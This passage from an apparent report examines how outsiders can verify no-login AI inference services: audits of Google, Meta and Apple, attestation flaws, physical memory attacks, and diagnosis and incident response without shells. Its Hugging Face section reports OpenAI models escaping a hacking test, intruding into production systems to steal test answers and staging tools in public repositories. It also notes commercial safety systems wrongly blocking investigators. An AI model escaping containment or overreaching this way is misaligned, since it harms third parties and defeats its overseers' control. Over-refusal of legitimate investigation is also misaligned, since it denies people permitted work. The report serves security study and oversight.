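- Staff can't read customer content in backups of the orchestrator's database, or see the keys that encrypt it.
- Staff can act on a customer's cluster only through commands that don't expose content, and customers who switch on audit logs can see each action.
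- Every command requires authentication and authorisation, and AWS logs and audits its use.
- The machines run only tested software from a trusted pipeline, which staff can't bypass.

NCC found "no architectural gaps" that would directly compromise these claims, so this too was a review of the design. The claim about audit logs is the most useful to an outsider because a customer can keep checking it after the review. However, AWS's software writes the log. Neither review covered Mantle, so a company sending prompts to Bedrock has to rely on AWS's description of it.

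### NCC's 100 days at Google

NCC looked more closely at Google's Private AI Compute. According to its report for Google, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work: 21 on the architecture in April and May 2025, 64 on selected components between June and September, and 15 on the public report.

NCC's consultants reviewed two lists, supplied by Google, of the administrative commands its staff are permitted to use. The broader list applies while a server is loading and allows repairs, and the stricter one applies once the service is running. According to Google, returning to the broader list requires a fresh installation, so nobody can use it to reach data in a running service. The consultants thought both lists were appropriate but didn't analyse how the servers enforce them. They also said they didn't know Google's internal systems well enough to confirm that the lists were complete.

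Crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory saved when it crashes, were another possible leak. NCC's staff lacked permission to test this themselves, so they watched over a screen share as someone crashed each of the three programs that, according to Google, handle raw user data. None produced a dump, but the tool for investigating crashes displayed the programs' error messages, which would expose a prompt if a program wrote one there. Google replied that its systems remove everything except fixed text from such messages. The test is reasonable evidence about those three programs on that day, but NCC had to trust Google's tools and couldn't confirm that no other program receives user data.

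NCC found a timing leak that could reveal who sent a request. A phone contacts a Google server for a token, then sends its request through an outside relay that hides the phone's network address. If only one person is using the service at a given moment, somebody who can see the times at both ends can work out whose request it is. Unusual habits, such as regularly sending very large documents, could also identify a user. NCC rated the risk Medium and the chance of exploiting it Low. Google replied that so many people use the service at once that their requests hide one another. NCC still considered timing the most prominent threat to users' privacy, because a lone insider could conceivably exploit it and would be unlikely to get caught.

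NCC also found weaknesses in the code that handles attestation. One function reported success even when no attestation result had succeeded. The consultants called it "a bit fragile" but noted that this situation shouldn't arise in normal use. The protocol also didn't verify a complete record of the opening exchange between phone and server, which might allow attacks, and the check on phones' certificates was possibly insecure. NCC rated both problems Low. In all, it reported 11 findings, three of them rated Medium.

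The scope of NCC's tests excluded the confidential computing platform, based on AMD processors, that isolates the servers receiving users' requests. NCC did test much of the software that relies on this isolation.

NCC concluded that users get strong protection from a rogue administrator, even one with full control of the hypervisors. But user data could still reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. Borg Prime, the internal service that checks the attestations, also issues the tokens that servers use to identify one another, and Google could make it issue one to an altered server that copies every request. NCC knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had failed to adopt, since some company has to build and run the hardware that reads the prompts. The review therefore offers more reassurance to a user worried about a dishonest engineer than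 to one worried about a court order addressed to Google.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's service

Meta gave its auditors more access before it launched Private Processing, its service for summarising WhatsApp messages. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by six consultants from Trail of Bits in February 2025. The consultants spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the full source code and access to deployed machines, and ran the service under hypervisors they had modified, as a hostile administrator might.

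NCC also audited the service, working 115 person-days in the first half of the year (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). The auditors mainly read source code, but also ran some tests in development environments.

Both teams found ways to reach messages without any login. Besides the altered settings and fake hardware tables that got past attestation, Trail of Bits found that the attestation contained no random number from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could therefore save its attestation and keys and replay them indefinitely from a fake server anywhere, and phones that connected to that server would have trusted it with their messages. Meta fixed this by tying each attestation to a single connection. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also rates the servers' failure to check the attestation of their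 NVIDIA GPUs as high severity. NCC found that a hypervisor could attach extra network interfaces to the protected virtual machine and might use them to take private data out. Meta has also fixed this.

Most of these are mistakes in how Meta built or configured the system. A review of the architecture could easily have missed them, which is a reason to read NCC's verdicts on AWS narrowly. After its audit, Trail of Bits found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing. NCC counted 16 of its 21 findings as fixed. Meta accepted the risk of four and hadn't yet fixed the last.

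The overlap between the audits gives a rough idea of how much they missed. Going by the titles and descriptions, about six of NCC's 21 findings match one of Trail of Bits' 28. Biologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The same sum here gives:

- estimated flaws in total: 28 × 21 ÷ 6 = 98
- different flaws found: 28 + 21 − 6 = 43

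That would leave about 55 flaws that neither team found. The estimate is crude, because the method assumes that both teams searched the same places and that all flaws are equally easy to spot. Many of the 43 were minor. But if the lists had been nearly identical, there would be more reason to think few flaws remained.

Severity ratings don't help much in comparing audits. Trail of Bits found that approvals of old software never expired and rated this Informational. NCC rated what appears to be the same weakness Medium, because an attacker could have kept using an old version with known flaws.

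Neither audit covered the relay run by Fastly, the approval records kept by Cloudflare, or AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, and Trail of Bits didn't attempt any physical tampering. NCC pointed out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The main deterrent against their helping Meta deceive those users is the damage it would do to their reputations.

### Apple's published software

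Apple opened its tools for examining Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to everyone in October 2024, after giving auditors and selected researchers early access. Anyone can list the PCC releases, download the programs in each one, and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. In the virtual machine, researchers can send requests to a demonstration model and modify or debug the software to see how it behaves.

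A researcher looking for a hidden login could search the downloaded programs for a shell, a remote-access tool or a command that returns the contents of memory. She could then run the release and try the commands it accepts. Apple has published the source code of some important components, including the program that filters the logs leaving a node. For most of the other components, she would have to work backwards from the compiled program, which is slow and makes a well-disguised command easier to miss.

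Outsiders would learn little from inspecting the software Apple publishes for Private Cloud Compute if Apple could run different software. The transparency log is supposed to prevent this, because a user's device refuses to send a request to a node whose software isn't in the log. A typical log computes a hash of every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the process until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to send only about 20 hashes, from which a phone can recompute the root and compare it with the published one.

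Meta's WhatsApp service seems to have had something weaker than a tree of hashes at the time of the audits, although the auditors gave different descriptions of it. Hess and colleagues call it a public append-only ledger. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no sign of a tree, only a list of items that Cloudflare had signed and published. If Cloudflare were dishonest or had received a court order, it could sign a special release for one victim and leave it off the public list, and the victim's phone couldn't detect the omission. Even with a tree, outsiders have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest log operator can show one root to the victim and another to everyone else.

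Meta planned to publish its virtual machine and container images, but to show the model and its standing instructions only to outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement. NCC suggested lodging copies with a third party, so that someone could later prove what the service had been running. Google publishes hashes of its server programs, which let outsiders recognise a program but don't reveal what it does. When NCC reviewed the service, only auditors with access to Google's internal systems could do a full check. Google has said it will let experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases.

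Apple also pays outsiders who find flaws. The largest reward is $1 million, for remotely running any code on a node with any privileges the attacker chooses. Someone who remotely obtains a user's request data outside the protected system can receive up to $250,000, or up to $150,000 if the attack requires a privileged position on the network. Running code that attestation doesn't cover pays up to $100,000, and an accidental leak from a faulty setting pays up to $50,000. The rewards give outsiders a reason to keep looking after each new release, and at least one has earned $150,000 for finding the flaw in PCC's start-up checks. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of safety, though, since nobody outside Apple knows how many people have tried.

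### Trail of Bits' criticisms of Apple

Trail of Bits went through Apple's PCC announcement line by line days after it came out in June 2024, before any of these tools were available. In *PCC*, Trail of Bits praised the design but raised several doubts about how far outsiders could check it.

Trail of Bits was concerned that nobody knew how much code Apple would release, given its reputation for secrecy. Apple has mostly answered this by publishing the programs and part of the source. Trail of Bits also wanted to know what information the logs could contain. The log filter's source code helps answer this if researchers keep checking it as Apple changes the software.

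The most fundamental objection was that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple makes the processor, signs the software and controls the keys used to attest to both, attestation can reveal a rogue engineer or an intruder, but a dishonest Apple could forge it. This is still true of the nodes with Apple's own chips. For the machines it added at Google in 2026, Apple requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for sensitive components, so it couldn't forge everything alone.

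Trail of Bits was also wary of Apple's GPUs, which had been tested less with AI than NVIDIA's. Earlier that year, the firm had disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one user of a GPU read a language model's answers to another user. Apple's M2 chip was still vulnerable in June. PCC now uses NVIDIA GPUs on Google's machines, but researchers can learn little about those GPUs from a simulated Apple node.

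Finally, Trail of Bits questioned Apple's plan for statistical audits of the load balancer, arguing that an attacker who controlled the load balancer could falsify the statistics unless the audit took place at the network level. Apple's October 2024 release includes a guide to how PCC routes requests, but the announcement doesn't mention a network audit.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the processor's signing key. In October 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks on the hardware that protects such keys. Each uses an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and its memory, so the attacker must open the machine.

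| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to memory protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |

A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities developed the Battering RAM attack. It uses a board that behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros. Intel says the attack makes it possible to read and write memory that SGX, its older type of TEE, is supposed to protect. The team had already broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment in an attack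 called BadRAM, which SecurityWeek dates to late 2024.

In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University only listened to the traffic between processor and memory. Because the same data can produce the same encrypted text, they could build a dictionary matching the two. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* considers the low cost the main advance, since people already knew SGX had this weakness. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM between $50 and $1,000.

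TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it works on the newer DDR5 memory and on TDX and SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. The Hacker News reported that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted attestation keys even from fully updated machines. With such keys, they could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI programs without any TEE protection, while a client's checks still succeeded. The researchers noted that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000.

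Intel and AMD don't plan to release fixes for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. That is consistent with the threat models for this technology, which Keysight notes have always excluded physical attacks. A locked building keeps most attackers away from the memory modules, but some operators promise more protection than the chip makers do. Meta wanted its service to withstand its own staff, including people with physical access to the servers. A technician who replaces memory modules has a legitimate reason to open the machine, and therefore an opportunity to attack it.

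These attacks also affect the parts that reviewers left out. In Google's service, the servers that receive users' requests depend on the AMD technology that TEE.fail and Battering RAM broke, and NCC's review excluded that platform. Apple's machines at Google use TDX. Nobody has demonstrated an attack on either service, and an attacker would still have to gain access to suitable hardware and direct users' requests to a machine they control.

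An attacker may not need to enter the operator's building, because he could extract the key from a server he had bought. Apple's ledger of the machines at Google guards against this. Trail of Bits found that Meta's service had no such check and rated the problem high severity. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs.

Such lists can't show whether someone has tampered with a listed machine. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended documents showing who had held each processor, and physical protections that would reveal tampering. But Bakos Lang and colleagues thought physical attacks improbable because they require access, special tools and advanced skills. Both reports came out in August 2025. Two months later, researchers showed that the tools could cost less than $1,000. Price is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, though the attacks still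 require skill and access.

### What each method can detect

The methods fail in different places, so an operator can cover some of one method's gaps with another.

| What an outsider wants to find | Commissioned review | Published software and transparency log | Attestation at each connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden command in an approved release | Possible if reviewers read the code or test live hosts; a design review may miss it | Possible if somebody recognises it in the published programs | No, because the release matches its approved measurement |
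| A path through the BMC | Only if the review covers the BMC | Only if the operator also publishes the BMC's firmware and settings | Not the path, only changes it makes to measured software |
| An altered node | Only on the machines and days of the test | No | Yes, unless the change is unmeasured or comes after start-up |
| A dishonest signer | Can reveal weak approval rules, but not a later bad release | Shows that a release is missing from the log, or preserves a bad one as evidence | Only if the client also checks the log |
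| A technician with physical access | Can test locks, seals and records | No | No, if he has extracted an attestation key |

BMCs are the most neglected entry in the table. Neither NCC's scope at Google nor Trail of Bits' list of targets at Meta mentions them. The omission is partly defensible for a system built on TEEs, because the hardware should protect the prompts even if an intruder takes over the host through its BMC. It is harder to defend for Google's TPU machines, which process readable prompts without a standard TEE. An outsider can't tell from the published review whether those machines have BMCs with a remote screen and keyboard, or who could use them.

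A hidden command is also hard for a reviewer or researcher to recognise, because it needn't look like a login. A diagnostic command that returns "recent errors" could return the prompts that caused them, and the only way to find out is to read the code or run the command.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence about the software would be a complete image that two unconnected outsiders could each rebuild from source and match to the measurement in the log. The operator would also have to publish the BMC's firmware, the settings that can change after start-up, and the full list of administrative commands with what each can return. No operator described here has published all of this. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta at least commit to a maximum delay between logging a release and publishing it. If Meta had to keep a release private for longer, perhaps because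 of an unfixed security flaw, an independent reviewer could examine the changes and report publicly.

Publishing the software doesn't prove that the running machines use it, so outsiders would also need to test live machines. The auditors, not the operator, should choose the machines and the day. They should receive the credentials of the engineers with the most access and try to open a shell, read a prompt and copy part of the weights, without installing new software or entering the building. They should then try again through the BMCs. NCC's crash test at Google was a small version of this, but Google controlled the screen. A successful attempt would show that the access remains, while a failed attempt by a capable team with those credentials would be stronger evidence that it is gone than another review of the architecture.

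To guard against the physical attacks, a third party would need to check the list of processors against the machines in the racks, inspect the seals, and trace a few processors back to the factory. This would be slow and expensive, but an operator could reduce the cost by keeping the most sensitive work in a few buildings.

Outsiders differ in how much of this they can demand. A hospital can read published reports and check attestations, but it is unlikely to get inside a data centre. A developer that rents servers for a valuable model can write inspections into the contract, and a government can require them by law. Developers and governments matter most for protecting weights, because users have no particular reason to check whether the operator's staff can copy the model. Even after a thorough inspection, outsiders would still have to place some trust in the processor's maker, which could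 have built in a way to read the data. NCC accepted that limit for Google's service, where Google both operates the service and designs the AI chips.

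## Can engineers diagnose faults and investigate attacks without logging in?

Engineers who can't log in to a node have to find faults and intruders using the information it sends out. Too little information leaves them guessing, while too much lets anyone who can open the logs read users' prompts without a shell. The dispute over diagnosis is therefore about what a node should be allowed to report.

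### What may leave a node

Ordinary servers keep logs in free text. Programmers add lines of code where they expect a fault, to record whatever might help diagnose it, often including the data the program was handling. An entry such as "could not read date in: Mrs Okafor, admitted 3 March with chest pain" might lead an engineer to the fault in seconds. It would also put a patient's details in a file that hundreds of employees may be able to search.

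In Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple allows only pre-approved types of log entries and metrics to leave the system, each with a fixed structure. The failure above might then appear as an error code, a stage of processing and the length of the request. Apple wanted to guard against extra logging in a new release, which could capture prompts without anyone noticing, and against load balancers that decrypt traffic, which could record thousands of requests during troubleshooting.

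On an ordinary service, engineers can search the logs for a pattern nobody had thought to look for before, inspect a program's memory, or watch each step the program takes as it handles a request. Apple's rule excludes all of this. An engineer can still study the counts she already receives, but if the nodes count long prompts and repeated requests separately, she can't find out how many repeated requests had long prompts without a new software release.

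Apple still supports some debugging. The contents list of its PCC Security Guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, includes "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities". Whatever these are, they have to work without an interactive debugger on the node.

Even plain counts can reveal something about a user. If only one customer sends documents of 90,000 tokens, the length alone identifies that customer's requests. An operator can report lengths in broad bands and withhold counts below, for example, 50, but this also hides rare faults. In an isolated design, the cap on outgoing data further limits the logs.

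### One wrong answer in 200

Suppose a service has 200 nodes, each answering 20,000 requests a day. A new release has a faster routine for choosing the next word, but the routine sometimes gives wrong results when a node processes certain numbers of requests together. As a result, 0.5% of answers, or 20,000 a day across the fleet, are wrong. Nothing crashes, and the nodes record every wrong answer as a success.

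An engineer with a shell would save recent requests and answers, look for bad answers, and rerun the requests that produced them with a debugger attached. At about 200 requests per bad answer, she or a script would have to check about 4,000 requests from users to find 20 examples. She might find the cause in an afternoon.

Without a login, she starts with the metrics. The error counts look normal, but the service may also count how often users ask for an answer again. Suppose this happens with 0.8% of requests on nodes running the old release and 1.2% on nodes running the new one. If each node handles 20,000 requests a day, ten nodes of each kind would record 1,600 repeats against 2,400 in a day, a gap far too large to be chance. She can return the fleet to the old release before anyone understands the fault. This works only if somebody chose the right metric in advance and a staged rollout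 left both releases running.

She can also send test prompts whose answers she knows. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of triggering the fault, the chance that 600 of them trigger it at least once is:

- 1 − 0.995^600 = 95%

The fault is harder to notice than to trigger, because the model also makes mistakes when the software works properly. If the model normally gets 5% of the test questions wrong and the fault raises this to 5.5%, the engineer needs to run about 31,000 questions on each release to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. She needs fewer if she turns off the randomness in the model's choice of words and compares the two releases' answers to the same prompts, though rounding differences will still cause some harmless mismatches.

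To find the cause, she can try to reproduce the fault on a research node, a machine with the same hardware and software but no users' data. She can have a shell and a debugger there, much as outside researchers do in Apple's simulated node. This fault depends on how many requests the node handles together, so she has to imitate real traffic rather than send one prompt at a time. The research node also needs a copy of the model, which puts the weights on a machine that allows logins, a problem for an operator worried about theft. Using a less valuable model would reduce the risk, but that model may not have the fault.

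If the engineer still has no answer, she can write a release that adds a counter, such as one that counts repeated requests, grouped by how many requests were processed together. After the usual review and signing, the nodes restart. Each node gives about 100 wrong answers a day, so ten nodes would provide about 1,000 by the next day. But every new question needs another release, so if review and installation take two days, five questions take ten days. The restart may also make some faults disappear for a while.

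An operator can save much of this time by building checks into the software beforehand. A node could recalculate one answer in every 1,000 with a slower, well-tested routine, using the same random numbers, and report only how many didn't match. In this example the fleet would check 4,000 answers a day and find about 20 wrong ones, and no prompt would leave a node. The check would miss any fault that affects both routines.

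### Faults that need real data

A fault is harder to diagnose if it occurs only when an English document contains a Thai name copied from a scanned form with an invisible character in it. Nobody is likely to put that in a test prompt, and the research node will appear healthy. An engineer might use extra counters to narrow the fault down to documents with two alphabets, but she may never discover the invisible character. With a login, she could save a failing document and find it.

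Users still have the document, though, so the operator can ask them to send in examples when an answer seems wrong. This works less well for a hospital that isn't allowed to share patients' notes, although its staff could try to reproduce the fault with an invented patient's notes. It doesn't work at all if nobody notices the mistake. A summary that leaves out one of a patient's allergies looks normal, so a fault like that could remain in a no-login service for months.

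### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers had some of these difficulties in 2025, when three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), internal privacy and security controls limited how and when engineers could see users' conversations, particularly those that users hadn't reported as feedback. This kept engineers from examining conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

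| Bug | Effect | Start | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Servers set up for very long prompts handled some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | First fix on 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts; obvious errors in code | 25 August | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
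| Compiler fault | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first bug got much worse on 29 August, after a routine change to the load balancer. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers during this period. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same servers as earlier ones, so some people had a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

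The compiler fault was even more confusing because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

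Anthropic says that users' specific examples, and the patterns among them, helped it isolate the bugs. Its engineers also wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler fault and shared it with the compiler's developers. Anthropic later added tests for unexpected characters. It also planned to run quality checks continuously on its production systems and to build tools for studying users' reports while preserving privacy.

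The postmortem only partly supports the case for logins. A count of short requests reaching the long-prompt servers would have exposed the first bug, and a count of Thai characters in answers to English prompts might have exposed the second. Neither count would include prompt text, though it is easy to think of the right metric afterwards. Engineers had more reason to want real prompts for the compiler fault, but a prompt that failed would often have worked when they tried it again. Anthropic doesn't say how many days its privacy controls delayed the diagnosis. It also doesn't describe these servers as a no-login system, so its engineers may have had tools that Apple's engineers lack.

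Test prompts still missed faults the following year. According to InfoQ (2026), a later Anthropic postmortem described three faults in Claude Code that neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product had caught.

Apple, Google and AWS don't appear to have published a comparable account of a fault in their no-login services. AWS comes closest, acknowledging that the limited commands on its Nitro hosts make a few faults harder to investigate. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because these companies know better than anyone how often their engineers have failed to find a cause.

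### Investigating a suspected break-in

Restarting a node often fixes a fault, but it can destroy the evidence of an intruder. Suppose the firewall reports that a node has tried to connect to an unknown address. The engineer on call drains the node and blocks all its traffic except the records it sends out, but doesn't restart it yet. She then saves the records from the node, the firewall and the load balancer before they are routinely deleted.

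Next she revokes the node's keys. She tells the key service to refuse the node, withdraws the certificate that users' devices check before encrypting a request for it, and changes any passwords or tokens it held. Finally she restarts the node from an approved image or, if she suspects the firmware, has someone replace the machine and send the old one to a laboratory.

On an ordinary server, an investigator would copy the memory before restarting, because many intruders never write their programs to disk. Apple's engineers have no command to copy a PCC node's memory, so leaving the node on preserves evidence that they can't read. PCC also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data, in case anything was left there by accident, and this could erase an intruder's traces even without a restart.

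| Evidence on a PCC-like node | After a restart | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder's program in memory | Gone | Records of each program that started or that the node blocked |
| Files the intruder wrote to the data volume | Unreadable, because the key has changed | Records of file activity, without the contents |
| Open network connections | Gone | The firewall's own records |
| Altered firmware | May survive | A new attestation, or examination in a laboratory |
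| Requests that users sent during the break-in | Gone | The number of requests and their times |

The problem in the last row makes it difficult to tell users what happened. If an intruder controlled a node for six hours while it was answering 20,000 requests a day, the operator can say that the intruder may have read up to 5,000 of them. In a system like Apple's, which hides users' identities from the operator, the operator couldn't work out who sent those requests, so it couldn't warn those people individually.

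The substitutes are only useful if an intruder can't alter them. As with the records of emergency sessions, the node should immediately send each log entry to a machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Each entry can also carry a number and a hash of the previous entry. If someone removes entry 4,812, the hash in entry 4,813 won't match the entry now before it. The node can also send a short "still running" entry every ten seconds, so that if an intruder stops the log, the missing entries set off an alarm.

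Even if log entries are protected from alteration, an intruder in full control of a node can send false ones, so investigators should put much more trust in what the node reported before the break-in than afterwards. The intruder may also exploit a bug in the program that runs the model and do everything from inside it. The node's records would then look normal, because he would start no other program and create no file. The firewall's records matter most in that case, because he would have to break into a second machine to change them.

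An operator could make an exception for investigations by letting a node save its memory in encrypted form, with the key split between several people, one of them outside the company. This would give investigators back most of what they lose in a no-login design. But it would be a form of emergency access, with the same dangers, and would break Apple's promise that user data is never available to its staff.

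### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a large intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI has confirmed in a technical report that its own models carried it out. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the test answers. Administrators could log in to Hugging Face's servers, but the case still shows how much investigators can learn from records.

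Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, the company's replay of the attack, puts the final count at 17,613 actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action came on 13 July, four and a half days after the first, once the security team had cut network access.

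Hugging Face got much of this detail from the attacker's own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that, while fighting off the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agent's logs from a machine elsewhere that the agent had taken over and used as a base. The company then matched those logs against its own records. The agent also stored tools and stolen files in two public repositories on Hugging Face. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* reports that analysts recovered 510 of the 544 items they found there, all uploaded in less than nine hours.

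A careful human intruder would probably leave much less behind, so an operator shouldn't expect to find 17,000 actions in its own logs. Hugging Face still needed its own records. It compared them with the traces the agent left and concluded that the agent had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. An operator that logged few kinds of event might have had to assume a much larger loss.

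Removing logins might not have kept the agent out. It first got in by submitting a malicious dataset, which made a processing program return local files and then run the agent's code. Fixed log entries could have recorded the program reading files it didn't need, but only if someone had specified such an entry in advance.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a separate post-mortem on the attack, argues in an article for the training organisation SANS that rebuilding machines is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly false. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because its staff couldn't tell the test's stray code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee's advice suits a no-login operator, who can replace any node without studying it first. But replacement isn't enough if the new node has the same flaw. Hugging Face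 also had to understand how the agent got in so that it could find and close the two weaknesses in its data-processing program.

Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and fake machines. Many of the agent's early probes were individually too weak to raise an alarm. But a single attempt to use a fake key is strong evidence of an intruder, because legitimate software never uses one. A no-login node could report that attempt without revealing anything about its users.

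Operators also need to plan these steps beforehand. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked playbooks for responding to AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. An operator that doesn't allow logins would need its own playbook, because its staff couldn't follow standard instructions to log in and copy the memory.

### Catching misuse without reading prompts

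Some attackers are the service's own users. Many AI companies use automated checks to find requests for help with attacks, such as writing ransomware. Staff can then read the conversation and close the account. Apple's staff can't do either for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), because they can't read a request or tell who sent it.

The operator can instead run a safety classifier, a program that recognises harmful requests, inside the protected environment. The node decrypts the prompt and the classifier scores it. If the score is too high, the model refuses, and the node deletes the prompt and adds one to its count of refusals. Attestation can cover the classifier along with the rest of the software, so outside researchers can check that it sends out only the count.

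Nobody can review the classifier's mistakes, however, and a good classifier still makes many when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- share of flagged requests that are harmful: 95 ÷ 1,095 = 8.7%

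The service would refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests in every million, and its staff wouldn't know which ones. They could test the classifier on invented examples, or ask users to report unfair refusals. If the node sent every flagged request to human reviewers instead, more than nine in ten of the prompts they read would come from innocent users.

Hugging Face's investigators first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, whose safety systems wrongly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. A provider whose staff could read the prompts could at least have reviewed the requests and made an exception.

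Classifiers also miss harm that is spread over many requests. An attacker could split a break-in into 50 steps that each look like ordinary programming. OpenAI's report says its production safeguards would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, but OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, having switched some safeguards off for the test. Even if OpenAI is right, detection would be harder on a PCC node, because the node deletes each request after answering it. Keeping a history inside the protected environment would help the classifier connect the steps, but the operator would then have to store user data and protect it for longer.

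Summaries of many conversations may help investigators find such patterns. Anthropic reports that when outside partners used its Insights tool, which groups data into clusters, some results revealed breaches of the company's rules. A similar program could run inside the protected environment and release only clusters that contain many users. It could reveal a new kind of fraud, but it probably wouldn't find a single skilled attacker.

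The classifier could also be used for surveillance. If a node can report how many requests concern ransomware, a later release could make it count requests about organising a protest, perhaps on a government's orders. Publishing the categories and logging every change to them would let outsiders object.

The risk of misuse depends heavily on the model. For a service that summarises messages, refusing harmful requests inside the node is probably enough. A company whose model can find new security flaws has a stronger reason to investigate suspicious users, and may offer that model only to identified customers who agree to some review of their prompts.

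### A trial with planted faults

Much of the disagreement about diagnosis is about how often the slower methods fail, which an experiment could measure. Outsiders would plant the same 40 faults in two identical test fleets, with traffic from volunteers who agree to let engineers read their prompts. One team would have shell access, while the other would have only fixed metrics, test prompts, research nodes and new releases. Some of the faults should depend on unusual details in the volunteers' documents, because these faults are the hardest to find without logging in.

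The organisers should record when each team stopped the wrong answers and when it found the cause. The no-login team might stop them almost as quickly as the other team by returning to an old release, even if it took weeks to find the cause. The organisers could then stage ten break-ins and compare each team's account of what the intruder took with what he actually took. If the no-login team missed only a few faults and never underestimated a theft, keeping shells for diagnosis would be hard to justify.

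Operators such as Apple and AWS could add evidence from real services now by publishing how long their faults lasted, how many they closed without finding a cause, and how often they issued a release only to add a log entry. These figures would not expose any prompts. A large number of unexplained faults would support the case for keeping emergency access.

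## Can a service without remote login recover from an outage?

Engineers can often end a fault before they understand it, by restarting a node or returning to an older release. Supporters of emergency access worry about outages in which neither works. How likely that is depends on whether the outage comes from one broken node, an update that broke the whole fleet, or the loss of the management system that carries the engineers' commands. There is much better public evidence about broken nodes than about the other two.

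### Replacing a broken node

When a node fails, a program can drain it, restart it and, if the fault comes back, replace it with a spare, without anyone logging in. The best-known figures on this are from 2024, when Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Training is a hard test because the GPUs work in step, so one failure can force the entire job to restart. In a service that answers users, the other nodes would keep running.

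Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions to a training job in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and more than 90% of the job's time went to useful training.

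Meta's engineers could do more than run a fixed set of commands, though. They could turn on more detailed tracing in a running job by changing a setting, without a new release or a restart. A strict no-login design would allow this only if someone had reviewed the setting in advance. Meta also doesn't say whether anyone needed a shell for the three difficult cases.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month training job that the Chinese company behind TikTok ran on 9,600 GPUs. The job spent up to 97% of its time on useful work. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine that had failed a health check resolved 33% of failures, trying again resolved 23%, and returning to earlier code resolved 9%.

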